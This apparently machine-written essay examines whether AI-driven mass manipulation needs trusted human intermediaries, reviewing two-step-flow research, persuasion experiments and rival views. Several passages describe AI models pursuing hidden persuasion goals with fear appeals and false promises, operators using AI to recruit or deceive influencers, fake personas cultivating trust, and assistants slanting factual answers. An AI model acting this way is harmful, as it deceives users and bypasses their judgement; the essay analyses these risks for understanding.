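# Whether AI manipulation at scale needs trusted human intermediaries to reach audiences

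## What the question is and the terms it needs

The question of whether AI manipulation needs trusted human intermediaries is about how a message gets from an AI system to a large audience, and what makes that audience believe it. Language models can write persuasive text at very little cost and hold a separate conversation with every reader. In many experiments, people have changed some of their views after such conversations. A whole population is harder to persuade than a group of paid participants, because its members must first come across an argument and attend to it.

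A chatbot could argue to a million strangers, one at a time, that their city should scrap a planned rail line. The same million people could instead hear the same argument from a friend, a pastor or the host of a radio programme they have followed for years. An AI system could have written the words in both cases, and the only difference is who delivers them.

An intermediary is a person, outlet or system that stands between a message's originator and its audience and affects whether the audience sees or believes the message. Pastors and radio stations are intermediaries. So is the software that ranks posts on a social media site, though few people would say they trust it as they trust a pastor. An opinion leader is a person whom others in the same circle consult or follow on a subject. Opinion leaders need not be famous. A colleague whom everybody asks about pensions is one on that subject,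 and perhaps on no other. As Druckman (2022) points out in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, the idea goes back to the 1940s and was one of the first in the study of political persuasion. It is central to the two-step flow hypothesis, which holds that ideas pass from mass media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. If that hypothesis holds for AI, AI manipulation still depends on opinion leaders. The rival views are that AI can bypass them, recruit them or take their place.

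An influence campaign is an organised effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what result. Threat models differ widely in how many people must be persuaded. Swinging a national election may require persuading hundreds of thousands of people, while a fraud may require persuading only one bank clerk.

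### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, changes minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) makes roughly the same distinction and notes that people often confuse the two. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, however, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, and concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client sound medical reasons to exercise but also shames the client about their body.

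Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. An influential account in the first group equates manipulation with hidden influence. This definition fits misdirection and subliminal messages well, but it fits nagging and guilt trips poorly because the victim can hardly fail to notice them.

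Most experiments on AI persuasion do not separate it from manipulation. Researchers generally ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after they read AI-written text or talk with a chatbot, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A change in the answer counts the same whether a good argument or a trick produced it.

Google DeepMind researchers tried to study manipulation directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). In their studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, a model pursued a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false promises, and another was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. In the policy conversations, manipulative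 tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In the finance and health studies, the manipulative version did better on some measures. The researchers called their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it includes any change in belief or behaviour, whichever kind of influence caused it. Both versions also concealed their goal, so both were manipulating on the hidden-influence account.

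Any conclusion about manipulation is therefore an inference from the experiments, and it could overstate or understate manipulation's effect. A liar can draw on more material than an honest advocate, but people who catch a liar may stop listening.

### Receiving and accepting

Persuasion has two stages. A person must first encounter and attend to a message, and then be open to what it says. Political scientists already modelled opinion change this way when Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to cover two opposing flows of messages. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he gave the stages the names still used, receive and accept. For Zaller, people receive a message when they are exposed to it and understand it. Whether they then accept it depends on how well it fits their leanings and whether they know enough to notice a clash. He also added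 a further step, in which people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied the two stages to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They objected that almost all earlier research on political persuasion by language models had measured only acceptance. An experimenter who pays people to read a text or talk with a chatbot guarantees exposure, while a political campaign spends much of its budget trying to get it. Simon says more bluntly that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

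A working formula puts the stages together:

people moved = audience × share who receive the message × share moved among those who receive it × share of the effect that lasts

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second term matters. Suppose a campaign offers all ten million adults in a city region a conversation with a very persuasive chatbot, and also gets a short, fairly weak item onto several popular programmes.

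| | Chatbot conversation | Item on popular programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who receive it | 1% | 60% |
| Share moved among those who receive it | 10% | 1% |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 50% | 25% |
| People moved | 5,000 | 15,000 |

The chatbot is ten times as persuasive and its effect lasts twice as well, but it persuades a third as many people because only 1% of the region talks with it. If 3% did, it would persuade as many. An argument about whether AI needs intermediaries can easily depend on a difference of that size in how many people talk with the chatbot, which laboratory experiments do not measure.

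Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern using more realistic figures. They estimated that a month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and win over about 21,000 of them. Conversations with a chatbot, offered to all 110,000 or so active American users of a paid survey site, would win over about 5,500. The comparison favored the chatbot because it assumed that the advertisements would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey experiment, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The median estimate from the experts they consulted was 14% for the advertisements, which would multiply the advertisements' total by fourteen. Chen and colleagues call the people won over "votes", although the experiment behind the estimate measured support for a policy on college tuition. Advertisers can also buy wide reach without a trusted person, so a chatbot's lack of reach does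 not by itself prove that it needs one.

The formula leaves several things out. Its middle terms are related, since people who follow politics closely receive more messages and are also better at spotting the ones that clash with their views. If a campaign reaches more people, the new ones may be easier or harder to persuade than the rest. Opponents' messages may cancel part of the effect. The formula also covers only people who receive the message directly, but someone who changes their mind may go on to talk to ten others, which is the role the two-step flow gives opinion leaders.

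### Four senses of "needs"

People who say that AI manipulation "needs" trusted humans may mean that nobody will see an AI system's message until someone familiar points to it, which is a claim about the share of people who receive the message. Or they may mean that people will see the message but disbelieve it until someone they trust repeats it, which is a claim about the share who are persuaded by it.

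They may also be thinking of action. A person can agree with an argument and do nothing about it, which is why Druckman lists behaviour separately from attitudes. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller discusses a finding by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues, then give those positions little weight when they choose how to vote. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, talking with the model made people more willing to sign a petition than reading the cards did, but made no significant difference to whether they donated part of their bonus. If it takes a trusted person to turn agreement into a vote or a payment, an AI system could change many opinions alone and still need intermediaries to get people to act.

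In the weakest sense of "need", a trusted person may only make influence cheaper, and a campaign with enough money could do without one. Cost is still a serious constraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

A claim can hold in one of these senses and fail in another. An assistant that people already open every morning needs nobody to introduce it, but it may be unable to get its users to a polling station. The estimates by Chen and colleagues pull apart in a similar way. The chatbot cost $48 to $74 for each person it won over, against $100 for the advertisements, so on cost it did better. On the number of people won over it did much worse. (The cost advantage rests on the same harsh assumption about advertisements; with the median expert's figure, an advertisement would win somebody over for about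 $7.)

### How to read the experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide who gets a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, and who joins a comparison group that gets something else, such as a video on an unrelated subject. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average. If their opinions differ afterwards by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. A comparison with an unrelated video can show that an AI system persuades people, but researchers need a comparison with human persuaders to learn whether it does so better than they do.

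Researchers often report the result in percentage points, which can refer to two measures. One is the difference in average position on a scale from 0 to 100. Simon describes a British study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations with AI models moved opinions by around 10 points on such a scale, and likens this to going into a bar mildly against beer and coming out lukewarm about it. The other is the difference in the share of people who agree with something. If 40% of the comparison group support a policy and 50% of the treated group do, the effect is 10 percentage points. An average shift of 10 points on a scale can come from everybody moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it need not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Both measures are net figures, in which people who moved away from the message offset some of those who moved towards it.

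Estimates of how much of a persuasive effect lasts can depend on how support is measured. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with a chatbot about tuition for undocumented immigrants raised support by 0.363 points on an index built from five-point scales. On a single question about tuition, with each answer counted as support or not, support rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the increase was 0.206 points on the index and about 5 percentage points on the single question, so the share that lasted was more than half on the index but less than half on the question.

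Other researchers report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely a set of answers spreads around its average. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 58% of it. Standard deviations let researchers compare studies that used different scales, but the same shift in points is more standard deviations in a group whose members agreed more to begin with.

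The last distinction is between the effect of being assigned a treatment and the effect of receiving it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of social scientists, gives an example in which researchers assign 100 people to a treatment and 100 to a comparison group, and 20 of the first 100 never take the treatment. Dropping those 20 would bias the comparison, because people who refuse are likely to differ from people who accept. Researchers can instead compare everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the comparison group, which gives the effect of assignment. NCEE's *The CACE Parameter* (2009), a technical report for the US education department, explains that this effect can understate what a useful treatment does for those who get it. If assignment raises agreement by 8 percentage points in EGAP's example,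 and has no effect on those who refuse, the effect on the 80 who took the treatment is 8 divided by 0.8, or 10 points.

In *Generalizing causal effects with noncompliance*, a study of door-to-door persuasion experiments, Chen and Huang (2025) regard the effect on people who take up a treatment as often more relevant to policy than the effect of assignment. For influence at scale, the effect of assignment is at least as relevant, because real audiences often refuse to listen. It combines the two middle terms of the formula, the share who receive a message and the effect on those who do. If only one person in a hundred agrees to a conversation that moves its participants by 10 points, the population moves by a tenth of a point.

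## The case that mass persuasion depends on trusted people

The idea that mass messages work mainly through trusted people comes from studies of American voters and shoppers in the 1940s. Between the world wars, many writers on propaganda had thought that newspapers, film and radio held great power over the public. They imagined an audience of individuals who were in touch with the media but hardly with one another, so that a skilful broadcast would affect them all at once and in much the same way. Later scholars named this the hypodermic needle model because it treats a message as an injection. If this model were correct, anyone who controlled a transmitter could persuade a nation without anyone else's help.

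### The Erie County panel

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld studied how voters make up their minds during a presidential campaign, as Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term against the Republican Wendell Willkie. His team stayed in Erie County, Ohio, from May to November. They interviewed about 2,400 residents and questioned a panel of around 600 of them every month, seven times in all. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*.

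Polls that question different people each time can hide a lot of movement. In a preface to the book's second edition, Lazarsfeld and his co-authors compare what 483 panel members planned in October with what they did in November:

| | Planned to vote Republican | Planned to vote Democratic | Did not know | Planned not to vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted Republican | 215 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 232 |
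| Voted Democratic | 4 | 144 | 12 | 0 | 160 |
| Did not vote | 10 | 16 | 6 | 59 | 91 |

Sixty-five people, or 13%, did something other than what they had said. Only 11 of them switched parties. Far more had planned to vote and stayed at home, or had been undecided and picked a side. If two separate samples had given these answers, the last weeks of the campaign would have looked uneventful, because the Democrats' share of people choosing a party would have slipped only from 42% to 41%.

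Undecided voters tended to vote like people of similar background who had made up their minds earlier, so Catholics and townspeople leaned towards the Democrats. When interviewers asked them who would win, their guesses usually matched the prevailing opinion around them, and many later voted for the candidate they had expected to win. Both patterns suggest that people's surroundings shaped their votes, although neighbours may also vote alike because they have similar interests rather than because they influence one another.

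Face-to-face contact was the main influence on people who changed their minds. Elihu Katz, Lazarsfeld's student and later co-author, recalls in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that the researchers then began to suspect that these everyday opinion leaders followed politics in the media more closely than the people they influenced. That suspicion became the two-step flow hypothesis.

The Erie County interviews could not test the hypothesis properly. The team identified opinion leaders by asking panel members whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas and whether anyone had recently asked for their advice. People may flatter themselves in their answers, and the team had no systematic record of who had influenced whom.

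### Decatur and Katz's review

Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* (1955) reported a study that tried to follow influence from one person to another. Interviewers questioned more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, about household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They asked who had influenced the women's recent decisions, then tried to find and interview those people as well.

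Each subject had its own opinion leaders. Young unmarried women were prominent as leaders on fashion and films, wives with large families on shopping, and women of higher social status on public affairs. Katz and Lazarsfeld concluded that personal influence generally outweighed media influence, and that any account of mass persuasion had to include the other people between a message and an individual's decision.

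The book became one of the most influential in postwar communication research, but three of its four subjects were ordinary consumer choices. People risk little by following a neighbour's advice about shampoo, but their political opinions may rest on party loyalties that no neighbour can change.

Katz (1957), in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, reviewed the Decatur study and several others, including one of how doctors adopted a new drug. Surveys normally treated respondents as unconnected individuals, but each of these studies found a different way to include the relations between them. Katz judged the two-step hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". Opinion leaders and their followers usually belonged to the same circle of family, friends or colleagues, and could swap roles when the subject changed. The leaders paid more attention to the media than their followers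 did, but other people still influenced them more than the media did, which suggests that the chain has more than two steps.

Katz was not a detached reviewer, since he had worked at the Columbia University bureau where the hypothesis originated. Later tests have been more mixed. In his foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), Maxwell McCombs warned that several of the Erie County findings might hold only for the time before television, when most American voters identified strongly with a party. Katz (1987) nevertheless thought that media campaigns still rarely produced massive changes of opinion, which the researchers of the 1940s had regarded as good news for democracy.

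### Five advantages of personal contact

Lazarsfeld and his co-authors gave five reasons why personal contact could succeed where the media failed. One is that personal contact usually has no political purpose. People who dislike a candidate can turn off the candidate's speeches, but they cannot avoid conversation so easily. Somebody who would never attend a meeting about a planned rail line may hear over lunch that it will double a colleague's journey to work. The colleague is only complaining, so the listener has little reason to be on guard.

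In conversation, a person can also adapt to resistance. A radio speaker who attacks the cost of the line loses listeners who care more about traffic, but a colleague who sees a bored face can switch to traffic or drop the subject until tomorrow.

People also benefit from agreeing with those they know. If every member of a sports club opposes the line, a newcomer will make friends more easily by opposing it too. A newspaper can't offer friendship to readers who agree with its editorials.

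The fourth advantage is trust in a familiar source. A man who has known his sister for forty years can tell when she knows what she is talking about and whether she has anything to gain, but he can seldom tell either about a radio commentator.

Finally, personal contact can win a vote without convincing the voter of the campaign's arguments. A man who does not care about the election may go to the polls because a neighbour offers him a lift and refusing would feel rude. Lazarsfeld and his co-authors found similar cases among the 65 panel members who said in October that they would not vote. Six of them did vote, all for the Republican, and all six said that a Republican campaign worker had called on them at the last moment and talked them into it.

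The episode involved only six cases, and the callers may have been strangers, so it is better evidence that visits persuade people than that trust does. Later field experiments suggest that visits rarely change which candidate people prefer. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections by Simon and Altay (2025), cites an analysis of 40 such experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero, and nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero. If friends do better than canvassers, the reason must be something other than meeting face to face, and trust is an obvious possibility.

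Some of the five advantages no longer belong only to people. A chatbot can answer an objection the moment a user raises it, which no broadcast could do in 1940. It is less clear whether a chatbot could make someone feel rude for staying at home.

### Why people discount strangers

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an explanation of why trust should matter so much. He argues that people are much less gullible than popular accounts of propaganda suggest. People need to learn from others without being misled by liars, so Mercier expects them to be open to messages but careful with them, a combination he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh any reasons given for it, and consider whether the speaker is likely to know and whether the speaker would gain by misleading them.

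Suppose a woman hears that a vitamin pill prevents colds. If a friend who works as a nurse tells her so, she may try it. She will be warier if the company that sells the pill tells her, because it profits if she believes it. If the claim comes from an anonymous account online, she has no track record to check and loses little by ignoring it.

On this view, mass persuasion is hard because people have an easy and sensible habit of ignoring strangers. Drawing on Mercier, Simon and Altay argue that most attempts at it fail or have negligible effects if the message does not fit people's incentives, preferences or values. They also cite an analysis by Altay and Jan Pfänder of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. It found that participants were good at telling true news from false, and that they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. In laboratory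 experiments, people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, but according to research that Simon and Altay cite, this effect disappears when people distrust the source.

Hovland and Weiss (1951) observed that people usually agree more with a statement when researchers attribute it to a prestigious source. In their own experiment, they gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. Trustworthy sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared about a month later, apparently because students remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. Distrust may therefore protect people from a message for only a few weeks, at least if they read it attentively.

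Mercier's account also allows an untrusted speaker to persuade through argument, because people who can follow an argument for themselves have less need to trust whoever makes it. Someone who sees the solution to a logic puzzle worked through step by step will usually accept it from anybody. Simon and Altay say that strong arguments can persuade a mass audience just as a trusted source can, and that chatbots can produce them. They add that chatbots may persuade best when the evidence supports their position, though a chatbot can also select facts to support a dubious one. Experiments are needed to show how much an AI system can persuade people by argument alone.

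### Cues from one's own side

Political scientists also argue that trusted people matter because few citizens have time to study a trade agreement or a tax bill, so many take their position from politicians and parties they already support. In Zaller's model, cues from these sources help people recognise and reject arguments that clash with their own leanings. A campaign that wants a party's supporters to accept a trade agreement might do better to win over the party's leader than to explain the agreement to millions of voters.

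In a study that Simon and Altay describe, repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely to. The statements were the same for both groups, so participants seem to have responded more to the speaker than to the content.

However, Simon and Altay cite research in which people stopped following their party when its position hurt their interests too much or was too far from their own views. Cues often lead people to the position they would have taken if they had been better informed. Learning where their party stands also does not make people less receptive to arguments and evidence, so a chatbot with good arguments could still partly persuade a loyal supporter.

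The trusted person in this argument is also more distant than the colleagues and relatives of Erie County. Party leaders speak to most of their supporters through television, newspapers and social media. They can be opinion leaders, but they do not work or live with their followers, so they lack most of the five advantages.

### The argument applied to AI

Simon and Altay apply these ideas to the fear that generative AI will swing elections. Many commentators had predicted that AI would disrupt the national elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered far less than traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie.

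They break down the fear of a flood of AI-written falsehoods into steps. AI must produce more misinformation than reliable information, people must see it and pay attention to it, and it must persuade them. For the sake of argument, they grant that AI produces only misinformation. They regard attention as the main bottleneck, because voters have limited time and already receive more messages during an election than they can absorb. AI-written material might have more effect on subjects where little else is available, though they doubt it would do better there than material written by people.

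A campaign may gain little from buying more exposure. Simon and Altay describe an advertising programme that showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Some of those voters will have ignored most of the advertisements, so either a lack of attention or a lack of trust could explain the small effects.

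Most people get their political news from a small number of sources they trust. If those sources do not use AI to mislead, Simon and Altay doubt that AI-written material from unknown accounts would confuse anyone. They expect trusted sources to be careful because a source's audience depends on its reputation. One of their examples is HugoDécrypte, the largest news influencer in France, who has built a respected news operation. They think being caught using AI to deceive would be fatal for most news sources. This argument is weaker than the one about attention, because partisan outlets sometimes keep their audiences after publishing falsehoods that those audiences welcome.

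In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay argue that a shaky smartphone video shared by the BBC will have much more impact than a high-quality video from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve how a video looks, but it can hardly make the person who posts it more trustworthy.

Their remaining argument is that more material will make a difference only if there is unmet demand for it, and the internet has long had plenty. People with unfavourable views of vaccines, for example, are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, which suggests that these sites mostly serve existing doubts. In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2023), the philosopher Dan Williams similarly argues that when people want to hold a belief, pundits and media outlets compete for money and status by supplying justifications for it. In such a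 market, the audience largely chooses its persuaders, and an AI system that produces more justifications is just one of many suppliers.

Felix Simon also makes this case on his own in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* (September 2026). He predicts that people will find reasons to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust. He expects the latest models to have limited persuasive power outside experiments, partly because changing someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds that AI persuades better than human experts in studies but sees no evidence of such persuasion outside them, although successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

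As a chain of premises, the case looks like this:

1. Attention is scarce, so most people never notice most messages.
2. People discount messages from strangers and from sources with something to gain.
3. Trusted people can supply both attention and belief, and nothing else can supply both on a large scale.
4. An AI system without the help of trusted people therefore remains a weak mass persuader.

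The evidence from Erie County and Decatur bears mainly on the first half of premise 3. It suggests that friends and colleagues can influence decisions, but it doesn't show what a machine that holds conversations might do. The conclusion also needs the second half, that nothing else can supply attention and belief together. The modern argument is less strict on this point than the earlier one, because Simon and Altay count the BBC and other news organisations among trusted sources. Someone who watches the BBC at home and believes its reports is relying on a trusted outlet, without any friend or colleague passing the message on. Simon and Altay also expect chatbots to gain trust as more people use them and the models become more accurate. In a 2024 survey they cite, 27% of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics, but only 7% used it for that purpose.

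People who think AI can bypass trusted people deny premise 2, or at least think the discount is too small to matter. They think a chatbot's arguments can persuade users who don't particularly trust it, and that advertising or a popular app can get people's attention. People who expect AI to recruit trusted people can accept all four statements, but they don't find the conclusion reassuring, because whoever runs the AI system might pay influencers, deceive journalists or write a politician's speeches. People who expect AI to replace trusted people deny the second half of premise 3, because they think users may come to consult and believe a chatbot much as they would a well-informed colleague.

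## The cases that AI bypasses, recruits or replaces the trusted person

### Bypassing the relay

The claim that mass messages no longer need a human relay predates chatbots. In *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, Bennett and Manheim (2006) argued that public communication in the United States was becoming a one-step flow, in which campaigns send finely targeted messages directly to individuals.

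*A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (Bennett and Iyengar, 2008) starts by describing the society that Lazarsfeld had studied, in which many people belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organisations. Broadcasters had to send everyone the same message, and these groups gave their members a place to work out together what it meant for them. A factory worker who heard a speech about tariffs on the radio could learn at the next union meeting what tariffs would do to the factory.

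By the 2000s, in Bennett and Manheim's account, people had drifted away from such groups, the mass audience had split among many smaller channels, and campaigns had learned to collect data on individuals and write for them. A campaign that knows a household drives to work and worries about its taxes can send it a message about congestion and tax, and leave out everything else about the planned rail line. The campaign then does the interpreting that the union meeting used to do. *Research Post #4* (2010), a student's summary of the article, gives the example of an Amazon page that lists what other buyers of a product also bought. Shoppers learn what people like them do without having to ask a neighbour.

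Bennett and Manheim thought opinion leaders still existed but had become more likely to reinforce their followers' latent opinions than to change how those followers saw a subject. If so, a campaign to change minds gains less by winning over an opinion leader than it would have in 1940.

People without a union or a church may be easier to address individually, but that doesn't necessarily make them easier to persuade. Two years later Bennett himself, writing with Iyengar, suggested that political communication might be entering another era of "minimal effects", because people with many channels can choose what they watch and avoid what they dislike. There was also some evidence that intermediaries had moved online. *Getting the Message Out* (2008), a study of a British general election, examined signs that the internet may itself have set off two-step flows, in which some people pass messages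 on to others.

A targeted advertisement in 2006 depended on a guess about its reader, and it couldn't adapt if the guess was wrong. A chatbot can ask what the reader cares about and start again, which makes the case that manipulation can bypass the trusted person much stronger than it was.

*The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) shows that Lazarsfeld gave much the same advice to educational broadcasters, wartime propagandists, supporters of the United Nations and opponents of racial prejudice. He told them that media campaigns seldom change minds alone, so they should add face-to-face contact. In 1948 he and the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that propaganda for a social cause usually needs at least one of three conditions to work: the public hears no opposing messages, the campaign builds on attitudes people already have, or personal contact backs up the media. They thought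 campaigns against prejudice had little effect partly because they rarely employed the expensive local staff that personal contact required.

If expense was the obstacle, AI removes it by conversing at very little cost. *Digital Opinion Leadership in the Age of Social Media and Generative AI* (Murphy-Reuter and Burke-Garcia, 2025) applies this argument to a benign use, public health. Health workers cannot talk with everyone who has a question, in that person's preferred language and with that person's experiences in mind, but the paper argues that generative AI can do so with anyone at any time.

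According to the argument for bypass, opinion leaders were effective because of what they did in conversation. They picked out the part of the news that mattered to the listener, put it in familiar words, answered doubts, and tried another approach when the first one failed. A chatbot can do all of this with a stranger, so a campaign that has one can manage without opinion leaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) lends this argument some support, since the chatbots in the study changed more opinions than real campaign advertisements did.

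The bypass view makes the doubtful assumption that the conversation persuaded people and the relationship did not. Canvassers also talk with strangers, yet their visits seem rarely to change which candidate people prefer. Defenders of the bypass view can reply that canvassers have only a few minutes and a limited stock of facts, and that party loyalty makes the choice of candidate an unusually hard test. A well-informed chatbot might be more persuasive about a new rail line. But it would still have to get the conversation started, and the bypass view offers few ways to do that beyond what money could already buy, such as advertisements or a place inside a popular app.

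### Recruiting people who already have an audience

The argument for recruitment is that AI makes it cheaper to get help from people an audience already trusts. The strategy is old. In a 1947 article that Pooley quotes, Lazarsfeld called face-to-face contacts "especially advantageous as a propaganda device", and he wanted media campaigns to support persuaders already in the community. AURA Lab's *Two step flow*, a university web page, likewise concludes from the two-step research that it is better to find and support well-connected people than to broadcast to a crowd.

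An invented example shows why an operator might recruit trusted people. Suppose that 200 local radio hosts and podcasters have 50,000 listeners each, with no overlap. An operator's AI system studies their programmes, writes to each of them in a suitable tone, and persuades one in ten to argue against the rail line. Those 20 hosts have a million listeners in total. If they persuade 1% of them, the operator has changed 10,000 minds by approaching 200 people. The very persuasive chatbot in the earlier invented example needed 100,000 conversations to change as many minds, before any of the effect faded. But one in ten may be too optimistic, because hosts constantly hear from lobbyists and have reputations to protect.

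An operator can find trusted people, pay them, deceive them or supply them with material. The cost and the risk of something going wrong depend a good deal on whether these people know they are taking part in manipulation.

A knowing helper is aware of working for someone else's campaign, like an influencer who takes money to criticise the rail line. AI can search thousands of accounts for people with the right followers and handle the correspondence with them. It does less to reduce the fee or the risk of exposure, since any knowing helper may later talk to a journalist. Followers also constrain influencers, who may have to explain themselves in the comments if they reverse a position overnight. Harff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Opinion Leadership in the Digital Realm* that the two-step flow is too simple for opinion leaders on social media, whose relations with their audiences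 involve partial reciprocity and accountability.

An unwitting helper passes on the message without knowing about the campaign. A reporter might publish a forged memo about the cost of the line, or a pastor might draft a sermon with an AI system and miss its slant. If Mercier is right that listeners weigh a speaker's motives, this kind of recruitment is the most worrying, because the helper is sincere and has nothing to gain, which hides the operator's motive.

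Murphy-Reuter and Burke-Garcia propose a similar arrangement for a good purpose, in which AI systems would give online creators accurate talking points to present in their own voices. Murphy-Reuter has an interest in the proposal because she founded an organisation that is developing an AI model for science communication. In studies they cite, researchers sent short guides to people who make videos about mental health, and the videos then contained more evidence-based material. One such effort, by researchers at Harvard, led to more than half a million additional views of that material. The guides' success suggests that people with an audience will use material that saves them work, and a dishonest operator can supply that too.

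Unwitting helpers can also stop a false message. A nurse who hears that a vitamin prevents colds may look it up before telling her friends, and a reporter may check a memo with the rail company that supposedly wrote it. The operator then has to deceive someone who knows more about the subject than the audience does.

An invented person poses as someone the audience would trust, such as a nurse, a veteran or a fellow parishioner. In *Mindless Reply* (2024), Mathew Ingram's article in the Columbia Journalism Review, Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos says influence operations usually agree with people and flatter them, then try to use the bond this creates. He thinks they work through kinship more than through facts, and that an operator could make friends in Facebook groups before moving to private chats. The researcher Renée DiResta describes a cruder character, the "reply guy",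 a fake account that only echoes other people's posts. Enough of these accounts can make a view look more popular than it is.

The invented person does not fit neatly under any of the rival views. The operator has bypassed people, since no human passes the message on, but the trick depends on the audience believing that a human is speaking. If invented people prove persuasive, audiences need to think they are hearing from someone they can trust, but operators do not need to find such a person. Invented people also start without a history. A man who has known his sister for forty years may have known a new account for only a week. AI may make it practical to spend months building the friendship, or the operator can impersonate a real person and exploit that person's reputation.

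### Replacing the person people ask

In the replacement view, the two-step flow still operates, but a machine takes the opinion leader's place. In *From SEO to AIO*, an essay for public relations professionals, Kozinets and Gretzel give the example of a small-town mayor who listens to the news and then sets the tone of that evening's conversations at the diner. They argue that AI systems now do something similar, since these systems help determine which messages reach people and may reinterpret them.

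Their essay covers ranking software as well as chatbots, but chatbots are more like the mayor because people can ask them questions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) calls chatbots political intermediaries. Zu thinks citizens who want a shortcut through a political question now often take the model's answer. Most requests are practical, such as explaining a court ruling or drafting a letter to an official, and some of the people making them would otherwise have asked another person.

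An assistant that people choose to consult largely avoids the problem of getting attention, which weakens the case for bypass. Murphy-Reuter and Burke-Garcia distinguish "push" communication, in which an institution decides what to say and sends it out, from "pull" communication, in which the person who wants information starts the exchange. A campaign's chatbot has to push, but a resident who asks an assistant what the rail line would cost is already paying attention.

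Trusting an assistant can mean trusting its competence, which is believing that it knows the answer, or trusting its goodwill, which is believing that it, or whoever controls it, is trying to serve the user. People often have one kind of trust without the other. A car dealer may know more than anyone about a used car, but buyers still doubt what the dealer tells them. A grandmother may want only the best for her grandson but know little about pensions. The nurse who recommends a vitamin to her friend is persuasive because the friend trusts both her knowledge and her intentions.

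*Do Generative Chatbot Persuade Users* (2026), a thesis on consumers who get information from chatbots, makes a related distinction between cognitive and emotional trust. Zhang and Sreepada's *Seeking With Sentiment* (2026) studies emotional attachment and the use of generative AI as an information intermediary. Being fond of a chatbot is not a good reason to think its owner means well, but users may find it hard to separate the two.

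Users may also never think about goodwill. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of calculator will not ask whose side it is on. Whoever controls the chatbot would then get the benefit of goodwill without earning it. Users who think about the company behind the chatbot, its advertisers or its owner's politics may be as wary of it as they are of the car dealer.

An AI assistant can replace an opinion leader without doing much persuading. When it argues for a position, users can weigh and dispute its reasons, but they may accept a factual answer as settled. If a resident asks about a proposed rail line and reads that it will cost 4 billion pounds, the resident may believe the figure and repeat it to neighbours without sensing that anyone has made an argument. An operator who opposed the line could have the assistant give the highest credible estimate and omit one or two benefits. Experiments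 in which a chatbot openly argues for a policy do not measure this kind of influence.

Human opinion leaders could mislead people in the same way, but there were many of them and they disagreed. If much of a country consults one assistant, whoever controls it comes closer to the situation Lazarsfeld and Merton thought so favourable to propaganda, in which the public hears no opposing messages. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that malicious people who gained control of AI systems could exploit users' reliance on these systems as authorities to run mass persuasion campaigns. Outsiders have less power, but they can write material in a form that AI systems are likely to pick up and repeat, as companies have long done for search engines. Kozinets and Gretzel recommend this to the public relations industry.

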